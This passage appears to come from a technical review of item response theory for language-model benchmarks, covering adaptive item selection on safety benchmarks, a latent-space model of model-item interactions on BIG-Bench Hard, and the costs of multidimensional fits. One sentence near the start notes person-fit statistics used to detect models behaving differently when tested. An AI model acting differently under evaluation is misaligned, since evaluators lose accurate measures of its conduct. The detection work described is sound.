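Choosing items adaptively clearly helped for two of the abilities and hardly at all for contextual harm. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as cutting costs by 97% to 99%, a saving that any ten-item test would give. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

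Finally, they use person-fit statistics to look for models that may be behaving differently because they are being tested. These statistics flag a model whose failures do not match the difficulty of the items.

### Items that suit some models better than others

The 2PL assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item with positive discrimination. But one model may do well on one group of questions and badly on another, while a second model of similar overall ability does the reverse. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such patterns with a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places language models and items on the same map:

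$$\ln\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert$$

Here θ is the overall effect of language model *m*, β is the easiness of item *i*, and the last term is the distance between their positions *z* and *w* on a two-dimensional map. Suppose two models both have θ = 2 and an item has β = 0. If one model is at distance 1 from the item and the other at distance 3, their chances of success are 73% and 27%.

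There is no discrimination parameter. An item that only weak models solve could have a position close to the weak models and far from the strong ones.

Luo and colleagues fitted the LSIRM to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Items from the same task often clustered by correct answer. To measure this, the researchers took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer as the item. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all ten match, the result was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions, 0.89 for true-or-false questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options.

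Web of Lies, a BBH task, has 122 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". BgGPT got all of the "Yes" questions right and all of the "No" questions wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A program that gave the same answer to every question would produce one of these two results without any reasoning.

Both models score about 50% on the task, so a 1PL fitted to Web of Lies alone would give them nearly the same ability and a roughly even chance of answering each typical question correctly. As with the points at 7.8 and 8.1, the fitted difficulties will also depend on the mixture of models in the pool. Local independence fails too, because even among equally able models, success on one "Yes" question helps predict success on another.

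To separate these leanings from the rest of a model's performance, Luo and colleagues added a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is correct. They ranked the models with and without this term. The biggest change in their examples involves a version of Phi-3-mini, a small model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The two models answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, a difference of 14. However, on 2,158 items, one model was right and the other was wrong.

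| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer effect, in logits | +0.84 | −1.30 |
| Rank with the answer effect | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |

Across all 1,348 models, the median change was 61 places. The size of the changes depends on how one defines the answer effect. When Luo and colleagues allowed a separate effect for each combination of task and answer, the median change fell to 22 places, and without the effect Phi ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th.

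A smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues is evidence against treating the second ranking as the true one, with the models' biases removed. They scored 17 models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks in two ways: by the option label the model preferred (such as "B") and by the full text of the option. If leanings towards labels had distorted the label-based ranking, removing the estimated label effects should have brought it closer to the text-based ranking. Instead, the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88. An answer effect may also include real differences in skill, because questions with different correct answers can differ in content.

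The evidence for the distance term itself is stronger. In a separate test with 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the responses and first predicted them using the answer effects for each task, without the map. Adding the map reduced the log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332 and improved the predictions in all ten trials. The hidden responses again came from models and items in the training data.

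The LSIRM makes θ harder to interpret. DeepSeek's θ is 3.89 and Phi's is −0.62, although they solved almost the same number of items. DeepSeek's greater distance from most items on the map and its negative answer effect cancel its advantage in θ. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their split of performance into ability, distance and answer effect is unique. They have not released their processed data or code, so others can't easily check how much another split would change the rankings.

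### What the remedies cost

The natural response to the HarmBench and BBH results is to replace one ability with several, which can require few extra parameters. Giving each type of HarmBench request its own ability added two parameters per language model, or 162 in all, and predicted better than an exploratory fit with two abilities, which added 877. The exploratory approach needs a very large number of parameters when there are thousands of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to about 25,000 item parameters on the responses of 134 models.

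In their case, adding abilities still improved the held-out likelihood, though by less with each one. They predicted all the responses of models left out of the fit, which is harder than filling in missing cells. A second ability reduced the log-loss by about 0.022 per response, a third by another 0.010 and a fourth by 0.003.

Choosing the abilities in advance keeps the number of parameters down, but someone has to decide which abilities each item needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses this approach with 41 language models. Its predictions of answers to new mathematics questions had an average AUC above 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 from one benchmark to another. These results are good, but a comparison with a one-ability model fitted to the same data would show how much the additional abilities improve prediction.

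With several abilities, an item may no longer have a single difficulty. If an item has *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1 and *d* = −1, a model has an even chance of answering it correctly whenever θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. A model whose second ability is 0 then needs a first ability of 1, but a model whose second ability is 2 needs only −1. In an exploratory fit, rotating the axes also changes the item's discrimination on each axis without changing any prediction.

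If each item depends on only one ability, it keeps its own difficulty, but each ability has a separate scale. A copyright request and a direct request that both have a difficulty of 1 are therefore not necessarily equally hard. The models also have no single ranking unless someone decides how much each ability should count.

Priors are the usual remedy for small pools of models, but constraining the discriminations alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a 2PL fit to 15 language models, with a penalty that pulled the discriminations towards 1. No discrimination exceeded 1.7, but the abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the fit did not converge. Only the product *a*(θ − *b*) affects the predictions, so when the penalty held *a* down, θ and *b* could become extreme instead. Priors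 on all three parameters would have prevented this, but with 15 models they would also have largely determined the estimates.

A larger pool reduces that dependence slowly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of respondents once there were at least 100, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The simulated respondents were independent, so adding variants of models already in the pool would help less.

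Removing near-copies deals with that problem but makes the pool smaller. Paquin and Jain repeated parts of their MMLU analysis using only the 869 distinct models among their 1,000. The correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to longer chains of reasoning changed by less than 0.002. The leaderboard comparison changed more: 22% of the 50 best models on MMLU as a whole were not among the 50 best on its science and mathematics questions, and this rose to 29% without the duplicates.

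Removing exact duplicates still leaves many closely related models. Keeping one model for each combination of family and size would reduce that pool to 50, too few to estimate separate discriminations reliably. It may be better to keep the related models and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families, which gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

The random halves in the AI-safety study have the same weakness. Thirty-six of its 192 models come from Alibaba's Qwen series, so both halves would usually contain many of them. An item that separates the Qwen models well will tend to show high discrimination in both halves, even if it does not separate other developers' models. Putting all of a developer's models in the same half would be a harder test, though it would leave fewer ways to divide the pool.

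Researchers can also limit their claims to the pool of models they tested. Stewart and colleagues, for example, state that their results apply to the 81 models in one release of HELM Safety. This approach needs no extra parameters or data, but it gives up much of the appeal of item response theory, such as scoring new models with item parameters estimated from old ones.
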